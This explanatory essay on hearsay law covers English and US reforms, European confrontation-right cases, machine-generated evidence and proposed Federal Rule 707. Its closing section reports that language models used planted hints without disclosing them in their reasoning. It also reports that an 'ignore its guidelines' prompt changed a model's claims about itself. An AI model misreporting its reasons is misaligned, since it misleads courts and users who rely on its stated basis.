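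The argument also depends on what lawyers do after a judge excludes their hearsay. Exclusion improves the evidence if they usually call the declarant to testify instead, but it leaves the jury with less information if they usually drop the point because the case is too small to justify the expense.

### What if nobody made the statement?

Lawyers have long argued that hearsay should also be excluded because the witness may be lying about what someone else said. The manager might have lost the watch himself and invented the cashier's accusation. Roger Park, a law professor and one of Kovera's co-authors, listed such false testimony among the possible reasons for the rule. Sevier counts it among Park's concerns about fairness, because perjury is an abuse of the court whether or not the jury believes it.

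Invented accusations are especially damaging to the innocent. Suppose, as before, that a cashier's report is right 90 percent of the time and so has a likelihood ratio of 9. Suppose also that nine managers in ten repeat exactly what their cashiers said, and the tenth always claims to have heard an accusation. Jurors would then hear an accusation in 91 percent of cases with a theft and 19 percent of cases without one, so the ratio falls to about 4.8.

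The usual answer is that the manager, unlike the cashier, testifies in court under oath. The jury can watch him, and the defence lawyer can ask when the conversation took place, who else was there and why he didn't mention it to the police. Mock jurors also seem to notice when a hearsay witness has a reason to lie, as the divorcing mother did in David Ross's videotaped trial.

If the manager were willing to commit perjury, he could also claim to have seen the theft himself, and no hearsay rule would stop him. Courts already trust juries to judge whether witnesses are truthfully reporting what other people said. If the customer sues the store for locking him up, the manager is allowed to testify about what the cashier told him to explain why he acted, and he could invent the remark just as easily then. A prison informant is also allowed to testify that the defendant confessed to him, because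 the hearsay ban does not cover a party's own statements. If the rule were really meant to keep out invented remarks, both kinds of testimony would be obvious ones to exclude.

Still, cross-examination doesn't fully resolve the worry, because a false report of a conversation is easier to defend than a false report of an event. If the manager claims to have seen the theft, the lawyer can ask about the lighting, the customer's coat and the position of the display case, and compare his answers with the security footage. If he claims only that the cashier told him about it, he can answer most of these questions with "he didn't say", which leaves the lawyer few details to check.

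The declarant is often the best check on whether a witness has invented the remark. If the cashier is alive and the defence can find him, he can deny having said anything, and a manager who knows this takes a considerable risk by lying. The danger of invention is greatest when the declarant is dead or untraceable, the remark was oral, nobody else heard it, and the witness who reports it stands to gain. A text message or a recording largely removes this danger, though the person who made the statement may still have been lying or mistaken. A court worried about invention could therefore demand independent evidence that an unrecorded remark was made, but that worry would give it no reason to exclude an email that both sides accept as genuine.

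## What happens where courts admit hearsay and weigh it?

England and Wales stopped excluding hearsay from civil trials in 1997, when the main provisions of the *Civil Evidence Act 1995* came into force. Section 1 forbids civil courts from excluding evidence because it is hearsay, however many people the statement has passed through. Previously, the *Civil Evidence Act 1968* (as reproduced by PacLII) had admitted hearsay only under particular statutory provisions or by agreement between the parties.

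The 1995 Act relies on safeguards instead of exclusion. A party who plans to use hearsay must give the other side reasonable notice. If he doesn't, the court can still hear the evidence, but it can penalise him in costs and give the statement less weight. The other side can attack the declarant's credibility and, with the court's permission, call and cross-examine him as if he had already given the statement as testimony. The court then decides how much weight to give the statement.

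### Weighing one statement

Suppose the shop in the watch case is in Leeds and sues the customer for the price of the watch. The cashier has moved to Australia, so the manager testifies to what the cashier said. Under section 4, the court must consider anything that bears on how reliable the statement is, including six listed factors.

| Factor in section 4 | The cashier's remark |
|---|---|
| Could the party reasonably have produced the declarant? | He could have testified by video, but the shop never asked him. |
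| Did he speak at the time of the event? | He spoke an hour later, which limited forgetting but left time to invent a story. |
| Is it multiple hearsay? | No, the manager heard it from the cashier himself. |
| Did anyone involved have a motive to conceal or misrepresent? | The cashier had a key to the display case and might have been blamed for the loss. |
| Was the statement edited, made with somebody else, or made for a particular purpose? | The manager had first asked, "Was it the man in the green coat?" |
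| Do the circumstances suggest an attempt to prevent proper evaluation? | The shop gave notice only a week before the trial, through carelessness or as a tactic. |

A judge would probably give this remark little weight unless something else, such as security footage, supported it. But the Act doesn't set how much each of the six factors counts, so two judges could agree about all of them and still give the remark different weight. A judge would also learn of the leading question only if the manager remembered it and admitted it.

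Sevier's mock jurors considered some of these factors without being given a list. They gave less weight to a statement that had passed through more people, and to one whose source a lawyer was shielding from questions. Jurors in the child witness experiments had more trouble allowing for prompting, so jurors may most need to be told about the fifth factor.

English civil trials are poor evidence of how jurors weigh hearsay, because a judge nearly always decides them alone. Inquests into deaths sometimes have juries, and *Law Sheets No 4 Hearsay Evidence* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2020) leaves the weight of hearsay to the coroner or jury. It suggests coroners may find section 4 helpful.

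Posner worried that, without a hearsay rule, judges would spend their time estimating how reliable each statement is. English judges can sometimes avoid this. According to the law firm Nelsons, in *The Admissibility Of Hearsay Evidence In Civil Claims*, a court can provisionally take disputed evidence into account and may not have to rule on its admissibility unless it turns out to be critical to the decision. That works best when the same person rules on evidence and decides the facts, because jurors can't easily disregard a remark that the judge later rejects.

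### Criminal trials in England

Parliament was more cautious about criminal trials, where juries decide the serious cases. Under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, whose hearsay provisions came into force in April 2005, hearsay is admissible only if it passes through one of four gateways:

- a statutory provision admits it;
- it falls within one of the old common-law exceptions that the Act preserved;
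- all the parties agree to admit it;
- the judge is satisfied that admitting it is in the interests of justice.

The most important statutory provision covers a declarant who is dead, too ill to testify, abroad and not reasonably able to attend, impossible to find, or too frightened to give evidence. The court must know who the declarant is, and fear is enough only if the judge also thinks that admitting the statement is in the interests of justice. If the cashier had died, the manager could repeat the cashier's accusation. If the cashier lived around the corner and simply didn't want to come, the prosecutor would probably need the fourth gateway. The judge would then have to consider nine factors, including how reliable the cashier seems, why he isn't testifying and how hard it would be for the defence to challenge what he said.

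The Act also gives the judge a power that the civil statute does not. Once the prosecution has presented its case, the judge must stop the trial if the case rests wholly or partly on hearsay so unconvincing that, given its importance, a conviction would be unsafe. The judge then either directs the jury to acquit or discharges it so that there can be a retrial. This allows a judge to admit a doubtful statement early on and reconsider it after hearing how much other evidence there is, rather than having to guess before the trial.

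But the power doesn't protect defendants from every retracted accusation. In *R v Joyce* (2005), three eyewitnesses to a shooting named the defendants to the police, then testified in court that they had been mistaken. The judge let the jury treat the earlier statements as evidence and refused to stop the case. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions. The jury had been able to watch all three witnesses explain why they had changed their minds.

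### Can a conviction rest on an absent witness?

The European Convention on Human Rights gives defendants the right to examine the witnesses against them. In *Lucà v. Italy* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights held that a conviction violates this right if it rests solely or to a decisive degree on the statement of someone the defendant never had a chance to question. Lawyers call this the "sole or decisive" rule.

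In January 2009 the Strasbourg court applied the rule to the English convictions of Imad Al-Khawaja and Ali Tahery and found both trials unfair. Eleven months later, in *R v Horncastle*, the UK Supreme Court declined to follow that ruling. One of the absent witnesses in *Horncastle* had described a serious assault to the police and then died of unrelated causes. Another, a kidnapping victim, ran away before the trial because she was afraid.

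The Supreme Court thought Parliament's safeguards already made such trials fair. It also thought "decisive" was too vague for a trial judge to apply, since almost any evidence might decide a close case. And it pointed out that more convincing statements are more likely to be decisive, so the rule would exclude the best hearsay and admit the worst.

The paradox is a good objection if the rule exists to prevent mistaken verdicts, but a weaker one if the rule exists to let a defendant face his accuser. This is because being unable to question an accuser harms a defendant most when that accuser's statement is what convicts him.

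The Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber, which reconsiders its most important cases, reached a compromise in *Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. the United Kingdom* (2011). It held that a conviction based solely or decisively on an absent witness's evidence is not automatically unfair, but that the trial needs strong safeguards to compensate. Applying this test, the court reached different results for the two defendants.

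Two patients accused Al-Khawaja, a doctor, of indecent assault. One killed herself before the trial, and the trial judge acknowledged that without her statement there would be no case on the charge involving her. But she had told two friends about the assault soon afterwards, and both testified. The other patient described a strikingly similar assault and answered questions in court. The Grand Chamber held by 15 votes to 2 that the jury had been able to assess the dead woman's statement fairly.

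Only one witness claimed to have seen Tahery stab the victim. That witness had said nothing about it at the scene, accused Tahery two days later, and was then too frightened to testify. Tahery could deny the accusation himself, but nobody else could contradict it. The Grand Chamber found that the judge's warning to the jury about untested evidence was not enough, and unanimously held that there had been a violation. Research on judges' instructions gives some support to the court's doubts about relying on a warning alone.

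*Schatschaschwili v. Germany* (2015) concerned two Latvian women who had been robbed in their flat in Göttingen. They went home and refused to return for the trial, saying the robbery had traumatised them. Other evidence supported their account, including location data from a car and the defendant's admission that he had been in the flat. The Grand Chamber still found a violation, by 9 votes to 8. A German judge had questioned the women before they left, and the authorities, who knew they might not come back, could have appointed a defence lawyer to attend but did not. That was the only opportunity for the defence to question them, and the other evidence did not fully make up for its loss.

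The test from these cases still applies. A court asks whether there was a good reason for the witness's absence, whether the statement was the sole or decisive evidence, and whether there were enough safeguards to compensate. Under *Schatschaschwili*, the lack of a good reason does not by itself make a trial unfair, though it counts heavily against the trial's fairness. Safeguards also matter when a statement carried significant weight but was not clearly decisive. No single answer is conclusive, because the court judges the fairness of the trial as a whole.

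English judges reach a similar result by applying the 2003 Act. In *R v Riat* (2012), the Court of Appeal told them to follow *Horncastle* and ask whether a jury could safely rely on the untested statement, without requiring independent proof that it is true. The *Horncastle* defendants took their own case to the European Court of Human Rights, which found no violation in 2014.

### Posner's proposal for the United States

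Posner would go further than the English criminal statute and drop most of the categories. In *United States v. Boyce* (2014), a case about a woman's emergency call reporting that a man had a gun, he agreed that the call was admissible but criticised the exceptions used to admit it. He wanted the residual exception in Rule 807 to replace much of the rest of the hearsay article. Judges would admit hearsay if it was reliable, the jury could understand its strengths and limitations, and it would materially improve the chance of a correct verdict.

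The condition about the jury's understanding is the most important of the three. If jurors can see how weak a statement is, they can give it little weight, and there is little reason to exclude it for the sake of accuracy. The danger comes from weaknesses jurors can't see, and judges often can't see them either. A judge who doesn't know that a teacher prompted a child's accusation will think the accusation is more reliable than it is, and will also think the jury understands how reliable it is.

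The usual objection is that such a rule gives judges too much discretion. The drafters of the federal rules considered a similar scheme in 1972 and rejected it, partly because rulings would be harder to predict and trials harder to prepare for. Parties also find it harder to judge what a case is worth in settlement when a judge has discretion over whether to admit the main witness's account. And courts disagree about what makes a statement reliable. When the Supreme Court abandoned its reliability test for the confrontation right in *Crawford*, it noted that one court had trusted a statement because the accusation was detailed and another had trusted a statement because the accusation was fleeting.

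This is a serious objection, but the categories are not very predictable either. Sevier writes that trial judges routinely get hearsay rulings wrong, and he cites a study of case law by Jeffrey Bellin and Diana Bibb, who remarked on how often hearsay errors appeared. A mistake about a category is at least a definite error that an appeal court can correct, whereas appeal courts usually defer to a trial judge's view that a statement seemed trustworthy. Posner's rule might therefore lead to fewer reversals without reducing the number of bad decisions.

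### Attacking a declarant who isn't there

A system that admits more hearsay depends more on the opposing party's ability to challenge it. In the US, Federal Rule of Evidence 806 lets that party attack an absent declarant's credibility as if he had testified. The party can also use the declarant's inconsistent statements without giving him a chance to explain them. If the party can find the declarant, it can call him as a witness and question him as on cross-examination.

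Rule 806 does not fully replace questioning the declarant. A lawyer may ask a live witness whether he once lied on a loan application, but if he denies it, the lawyer generally can't introduce the application to prove the lie. An absent declarant can't be asked at all. In *United States v. Saada* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the ban on outside proof still applied even though the declarant, a former judge who had lost his office for misconduct, was dead. Other courts have been more willing to allow such evidence.

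In England, the *Civil Evidence Act 1995* keeps the restriction, so a party can't prove anything about an absent declarant that it couldn't have proved if he had testified and denied it. The criminal statute lets the judge lift the restriction. The criminal rule seems better, because the restriction exists to prevent disputes over side issues after a witness has answered, and an absent declarant hasn't answered anything.

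### Recent changes to the US rules

US rule-makers have been gradually allowing more hearsay into evidence. In 2019 they relaxed Rule 807, which had required guarantees of trustworthiness equivalent to those of the other exceptions. More changes, listed in Carolina Academic Press' *2023-24 Supplement to Evidence* (2023), took effect on 1 December 2024. One lets a party use a dead person's statement against the estate if it would have been admissible against him while he was alive. Another requires judges to consider both supporting and contradicting evidence when deciding whether to trust an absent declarant's confession that exposes him to criminal liability. A related change to Rule 613 normally requires lawyers to let a witness explain or deny an inconsistent statement before they introduce other evidence of it, according to American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec.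 1, 2024*.

The amendment to Rule 801(d)(1)(A), which covers inconsistent statements by witnesses who do testify, is a larger step. Suppose the cashier told his manager that he saw the customer take the watch, but testifies at trial that he isn't sure who took it. Under the amendment, jurors may treat the earlier remark as evidence of the theft, not just as a reason to doubt his testimony. The judge can still exclude the remark if its dangers substantially outweigh its value.

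The committee that advises on the evidence rules approved the change by 8 votes to 1. Its chairman, the federal judge Jesse Furman, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2025) that the change removes the need for a confusing instruction to jurors and matches the practice of many states, including California. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers supported it, even though prosecutors will be able to use it when a witness withdraws an accusation.

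The old restriction rested partly on a fear that informal statements would be hard to prove. In its note, published by U.S. Courts, the committee answers that they are no harder to prove than any other unrecorded fact. Another fear was that a lawyer could not usefully cross-examine a witness who denied making the statement. The committee thinks cross-examination is still effective, but this is the weakest part of its case. If the cashier insists that he never accused anybody, the defence lawyer will welcome the answer, but she can't ask him how well he saw the man he supposedly accused. Jurors who think he is lying about the conversation are left with an accusation that nobody has properly tested.

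In late November 2026, the amendment had not yet taken effect. The U.S. Supreme Court set 1 December as the effective date and ordered that the new rule also govern cases already under way, where that is just and practicable. *Changes to Bankruptcy Rules, Fees, Chapter 13 Eligibility* (Rao, 2026) still listed the same date for a set of bankruptcy amendments on the same timetable.

No proposal like Posner's is close to adoption. All the amendments that the committee put forward in May 2026 would keep the hearsay categories. Furman's next *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) describes one that would amend Rule 104 to say that a party offering evidence must normally show that the facts making it admissible are more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. The Supreme Court has required this since 1987, so the change would mainly remind judges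 of the standard if they have been admitting doubtful evidence and leaving the doubts to the jury.

### Has admitting more hearsay changed verdicts?

None of these statutes, judgments and committee reports includes data on whether admitting more hearsay changed trial outcomes or made more of them wrong. English experience shows that courts can work without a general ban on hearsay in civil cases and with a looser one in criminal cases, but not that they decide cases more accurately as a result.

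The effect of the criminal reform would be hard to measure from court statistics. The reform applied throughout England and Wales from the same day, which left no courts under the old rule for comparison. Only four months earlier, another part of the same Act had made it easier to tell juries about a defendant's previous misconduct. A rise in convictions could have come from either change, and it might have meant that juries were convicting more guilty people, more innocent people or both. Juries don't give reasons, and English law makes it a crime, with few exceptions, to ask jurors what they said while deliberating.

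Appeals are not a much better measure. Appeal courts usually review whether the judge applied the rules correctly, and a jury can convict the wrong person on hearsay that the judge was right to admit. Researchers would learn more from trials in which DNA or a recording later established who committed the crime. They could check how often the hearsay had pointed to the right person, and whether juries tended to believe the hearsay that was accurate. But such evidence is unusual, and hearsay might be more or less reliable in cases without it.

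## How do courts treat statements made by machines?

US hearsay law does not cover a machine's output, because Rule 801 limits the definition of hearsay to statements by people. Suppose the shop's security system had logged "Case 4 opened, watch removed, 15:42". The defence lawyer couldn't cross-examine the system, just as she couldn't cross-examine an absent cashier, but a hearsay objection to the log would fail.

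A federal appeals court applied the definition this way in *United States v. Hamilton* (2005), which concerned child pornography posted to an internet newsgroup. Each image had a header that gave the poster's screen name, the date, and the computer's internet address. The defendant argued that the headers were hearsay. The court disagreed because the computer hosting the newsgroup had generated them without help from a person.

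Whether a mark on a computer image is hearsay can depend on whether a person or a program made it. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a defendant accused of re-entering the country illegally said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors responded with a Google Earth image that showed a digital tack north of the border, labelled with the agents' GPS coordinates. A federal appeals court held that the tack was not hearsay if the program had placed and labelled it after somebody typed in the coordinates. It would have been hearsay if a person had placed it by hand and written the label, even though the jury would have seen the same image.

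Furman gives a different reason in his May 2026 report for the committee that advises on the federal evidence rules. He writes that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output because the solution to hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rule still applies to what a dead cashier said, and nobody can cross-examine him either. The wording of Rule 801 is the better reason.

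### Stored, calculated and composed

Much of what comes out of a machine is still a person's statement. If the cashier texts his manager "I saw that man take the watch", the phone only stores and delivers his words, so the message is as much hearsay as if he had said it aloud.

Other output is the result of a calculation. A breath-testing device turns a measurement into an alcohol level, and a face-recognition program turns two photographs into a similarity score. People built the device and chose its inputs, but nobody asserted that the driver was over the limit. The hearsay rule therefore doesn't cover the output, though it does cover an analyst's own note about which sample she tested.

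A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can write text that reads like testimony. Suppose the manager pastes the cashier's message and some stills from the security footage into a chatbot and asks who took the watch. It answers, "The man in the green coat." The hearsay rule would stop the manager from repeating the cashier's accusation but, as worded, would not stop him from repeating the chatbot's answer. In an abstract reproduced in Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives a similar example in which a crime victim or a police officer tells the jury that ChatGPT has identified the defendant as the culprit, and no rule of evidence clearly forbids it.

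The customer's lawyer could reasonably reply that the chatbot was only passing on what the cashier had written. If so, the cashier is a declarant and his accusation needs its own hearsay exception. But the chatbot's answer may draw on both the message and the pictures, and nobody can easily tell how much came from each. The judge could also exclude the answer as more misleading than useful. That decision would depend on the judge's view of chatbots rather than on any settled rule about them.

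### How a machine can mislead

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that courts were wrong to treat machines as if they raised none of the problems that justify the hearsay rule. Jurors who rely on a machine's output are trusting a source whose workings they can't see, and Roth calls the resulting risks "black box" dangers. These risks exist even though a machine doesn't forget what happened or hold a grudge against the defendant, as a human witness might.

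Some machine errors come from the design. A programmer can build in a falsehood, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over. More often the designers make an honest but poor choice, such as training a face-recognition program mostly on photographs of white men. Other errors come from the input. An operator may enter the wrong sample number or upload a frame in which a hat hides half the face. Even a well-designed machine with the right input can malfunction, for example because a sensor has worn out.

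Roth rejects fitting machine output into existing law by treating it as the programmer's hearsay. The programmer made no claim about the man at the watch counter and may never have heard of the shop. Her testimony would help with a design error but not with a bad photograph, and if the program learned from data, she may not know why it reached a particular answer.

### What could replace cross-examination?

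Roth proposes that courts use tests suited to machines instead. Suppose the shop runs its footage through a face-recognition program, which reports that the man at the counter matches a photograph of the customer.

**Disclosure** would let the customer's lawyer learn before trial which program and version the shop used, what settings it chose and which images it supplied. She might discover that the shop tried four frames and got a match from only one. Ontario may soon require something similar in civil cases. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has proposed that parties disclose which AI systems they used, how developers trained those systems and what prompts the parties entered, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

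**Access to the program** would let the customer's expert run it. She could submit the other three frames, or a photograph of a different man in the same coat. A lawyer can't test a human witness this way, because nobody can restage the theft in better light and see whether the cashier still picks the same man. Access can also mean reading the code. In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's highest court considered a breath-testing device after outside experts had examined its software. They had found a programming error that could distort the result when a driver gave a third sample. Questioning the police officer who operated the device would not have revealed the error. The court required a correction.

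Companies often resist this kind of access. National Law Review's *AI Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that many of the most capable tools are proprietary and their makers are reluctant to reveal methods that took years and a great deal of money to develop.

**Validation on known cases** measures how often the program is right when the testers already know the answer. Courts almost never have this information about a human declarant such as the cashier, because nobody has tested him on a large set of known thefts. But an error rate is an average, so it doesn't show whether the program was wrong on this occasion, and it may not hold for images unlike those in the test.

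**Prior outputs** serve the same purpose as a witness's earlier statements. If the program matched the same footage to somebody else last week, the jury should know. The lawyer could also ask a chatbot the same question twenty times. If it named the customer in twelve answers and another man in eight, she could point to the inconsistency in her closing speech. Twenty identical answers would prove less, because the chatbot could be making the same mistake every time.

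**Questioning the designers** is the closest of the five to ordinary cross-examination. Designers can explain why the program reports a match at one score but not at a slightly lower one, and can say whose photographs they trained it on. Their testimony is least useful for systems that nobody fully understands, which may be the ones a jury most needs explained.

Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn, also law professors, generalised the point in *Beyond the Witness* (2019). They argue that evidence law is built around individual witnesses, although much modern evidence comes from standardised processes in which no individual matters much. The sensible way to challenge such evidence is to test the process. This applies to laboratories and routine business records as well as to software. A party challenging business records, for example, can find out how often the firm's entries are wrong.

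Their approach works best when a process does the same thing many times under similar conditions, as a breath-testing device does. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that has just read one text message and three blurry stills, because nobody has a record of how it performs on that task, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time of the trial. A court could reasonably conclude that such output comes from an untested process and should be excluded.

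### Proposed Rule 707

Federal courts already examine experts' methods under Rule 702, which requires a party offering expert testimony to show that it will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that it is the product of reliable principles and methods, and that the expert has applied them reliably to the case. An expert who relies on AI has to meet the same standard. But the rule does not clearly apply when a party offers the AI's output without an expert, either directly or through someone who, in Furman's phrase, merely "pressed the button".

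A party that offers machine output without an expert faces a much lower standard. The party has to offer enough evidence for a jury to find that the process produces an accurate result, and for some computer records a written certificate can replace a witness. The committee drafted Rule 707 to stop parties from avoiding Rule 702 in this way. The version it published in August 2025 would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to satisfy the four requirements of Rule 702 if the evidence "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the rule exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales. The committee's example of evidence the rule would cover was an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor had missed something.

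If the shop in the watch case offered the match through a security guard who knew only how to run the search, Rule 707 would apply to the program, because a human expert who compared the faces would have to satisfy Rule 702. Suppose the manufacturer tested the program on clear, front-facing photographs, and it declared a match for 90 in 100 pairs that showed the same person and for 1 in 1,000 pairs that showed different people (all the figures here are invented). A match would then have a likelihood ratio of 900, far higher than any of the ratios worked out earlier for the cashier.

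But the shop's footage comes from a ceiling camera. On such images, the program finds 60 in 100 true matches and wrongly matches 5 in 100 pairs of strangers, so the ratio is 12. If the shop searched photographs of 1,000 known customers, about 50 innocent people would match. The manufacturer's study might satisfy the requirement of a reliable method, but it would not show that the shop had applied the method reliably to this footage. The guard couldn't show that either, so the judge should exclude the match unless the shop found better evidence. Under the present rules, however, the guard's testimony that the program generally works might be enough to get the match before the jury.

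### What critics said, and how the committee replied

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) scheduled public hearings on the proposal for 15 and 29 January 2026 and took written comments until 16 February. The minutes attached to Furman's report record 59 comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Many critics thought that "machine-generated" covered too much. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, warned that the phrase could subject location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit, to the standards for expert testimony. The committee largely agreed, and its redraft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead and drops the exemption for simple instruments. But the redraft borrows wording from a 2020 statute to define AI as a machine-based system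 that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. A car's navigation system does that when it estimates an arrival time, so the new term may not be much narrower than the old one.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. The worry makes sense if lawyers see a rule for machine evidence offered without an expert as an invitation to leave the expert out. In reply, the committee redrafted the rule to require that a party ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. A judge could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances, and the draft note mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies that indicate a low error rate. Some commenters wanted to require an expert every time, while others thought good validation should be enough.

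The objection is also weaker than it looks, because parties can already offer AI output without an expert and usually face a lower standard when they do. Rule 707 could make matters worse only in courtrooms where judges now exclude such evidence.

Another group objected to applying the standard for human experts to machines. In testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) circulated for the January hearing, one critic argued that judges should not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms, and that the committee should write separate standards. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, answered that parties often present AI output through an expert, so under separate standards a judge would have to assess the same testimony twice, once as AI output and once as expert opinion. That would be a real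 inconvenience, but the draft note partly supports the critic's point, because it has to explain what Rule 702 means for a machine.

The note's list is close to Roth's. Judges would consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anybody has tested the system in similar circumstances, and what records it keeps. They would also ask whether independent evaluators and the opposing party can access it. Roth attended the committee's May meeting as an invited guest.

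The note advises judges to find, in most cases, that a party has not shown a system to be reliable if nobody can explain how it works. But it also lets the party overcome this problem by having an expert describe the system's training and produce studies with a low error rate. These positions are hard to reconcile, and the second seems more sensible. Many people can recognise a friend's walk without being able to explain how, and a judge deciding whether to trust them would do better to test them than to demand an explanation.

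The committee also acknowledged that jurors might struggle to judge properly admitted machine output, because nobody could question the machine in front of them. It suggested that the opponent could call her own expert or show that the system had produced contradictory output, much as Rule 806 lets her attack the credibility of an absent declarant. The judge could also warn jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong. Judging by research on other jury instructions, the warning would help more if the judge explained why this kind of system makes mistakes.

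Some commenters thought it was too early for any rule because courts had seen few problems. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

### Where the proposal stands

The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the rule, with the Department of Justice dissenting, but decided on 7 May 2026 not to advance it. The committee agreed that the redraft had changed enough to need a second round of public comment, but chose not to start one until specialists in AI and law had examined the redraft. Furman said at the same meeting that a companion proposal on deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI, could not take effect before December 2028 even if the committee published it that summer. On the same timetable, a version of Rule 707 published in the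 summer of 2027 would take effect in December 2029.

The specialists met the committee in Boston on 15 October. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), they struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, which a judge would have to do before knowing whether Rule 707 applied. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

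### Should a machine count as a declarant?

Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. A witness then generally couldn't testify to what an AI system told them. Bellin stresses that courts would still admit acceptable AI statements under the existing hearsay exceptions.

Under the proposal, the answer from the manager's chatbot would be hearsay and would probably fit no exception. The face-recognition match might qualify under the residual exception in Rule 807, if the shop could show by proper testing that the match was trustworthy. Rule 806 would give the customer's lawyer a clear right to use the program's contradictory outputs.

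Some of the other exceptions would fit machines badly because they are justified by human psychology. A security system that announces "Watch removed" as the case opens would meet the exception for present sense impressions, because it describes an event as it happens. Speaking immediately is supposed to make a person more trustworthy, but it offers no comparable protection against a badly trained program, which makes its mistakes instantly. Judges would need to add a reliability check, which would bring them back to something like Rule 707. They would also need to decide which machines count as AI, a question the specialists in Boston could not settle.

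## Should AI claims that cannot be probed be discounted as hearsay is?

The usual objection to the cashier's second-hand accusation is that nobody can question him. If the manager's chatbot, a language model, names the man in the green coat, the customer's lawyer can ask it as many questions as she likes and it will answer them all, but its answers may have little to do with why it named him.

When the cashier testifies that he stood a metre from the counter, his answer normally depends on where he stood. A language model builds its answers from patterns in its training text. If someone asks for its reasons, it can produce the kind of reason people usually give, regardless of what led to the claim. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a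 minority of their written reasoning.

In the watch case, the chatbot might say that it recognised the man from the security footage when it had really relied on the cashier's text message. The jury would then think it had two independent pieces of evidence, the cashier's accusation and the chatbot's identification, when it had only one.

People misreport their reasons too. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found in 1977 that people confidently explain their own behaviour even when they can't know what caused it. But a cross-examiner can also ask the cashier about the distance, the light and his glasses. He knew about these at the time, and other people can often check them. The chatbot was never in the shop, so the lawyer will usually learn more by testing its claim than by asking it to explain itself.

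### Testing the claim instead of the explanation

Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly is a useful but far from perfect test. Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so a model that is guessing will often change its answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured something close to this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They recorded the probability that two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, assigned to each option in a multiple-choice question, which is roughly how often the model would pick that option if asked repeatedly. A right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

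Rewording a question can show whether the answer depends on the wording. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked a small model "Are you conscious?" 25 times, and it denied being conscious 23 times. Anybody who only repeated that question would have thought the answer was stable. But when she asked for one word and no hedging, the model gave 15 denials and 9 assertions, and when she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it asserted that it was conscious 19 times out of 25.

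A lawyer could do the same with the chatbot by asking, "It was the woman in the red scarf, wasn't it?" If the chatbot agreed, its identification of the man in the green coat would be very weak evidence.

Consistency checks use different questions whose answers limit one another. If the chatbot puts the theft at 15:42 and also says that the man left at 15:40, at least one answer is wrong. The lawyer should ask these questions in separate sessions, because a model that has access to its earlier answers can easily make later ones match. Separate sessions would work less well on a lying witness, who remembers what he said yesterday. But consistency checks can't catch a false story that is consistent, such as one in which the chatbot has mistaken one man for another.

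In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Each model has an incentive to point out the other's mistakes, as opposing lawyers do. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that only the debating models could read. People who judged the debates chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

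Debate works less well if both models share a mistake, since neither will point it out, or if the judge rewards whichever model argues more impressively. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) give some reason to worry about the judge. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changing people's minds. Their participants heard only one side, though, and an opponent might have exposed some of the inaccurate claims.

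Scoring a model on questions with known answers is the only one of these methods to measure accuracy directly, and it is the basis of the validation that Andrea Roth recommends for machines in court. The score depends heavily on the questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that GPT-3.5 was unsure of, and it got 55 percent right. It would have scored higher on an easier set.

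The shop could stage 200 thefts with actors and count how often the chatbot picked the right person. The count would be good evidence of its accuracy on staged thefts filmed by the same camera, weaker evidence of its accuracy on a real thief who was trying not to be seen, and no evidence of whether it could judge what the thief intended. People often consult a model because they don't know the answer, so they may be unable to score the claims they most need to check.

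### Claims a model makes about itself

A model's claims about its own inner states are the hardest to score, because nobody has an independent list of right answers. Šekrst looked instead at where such claims come from. She studied two model families, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers published versions saved at many points during training. She also counted phrases in large collections of text used to train such models.

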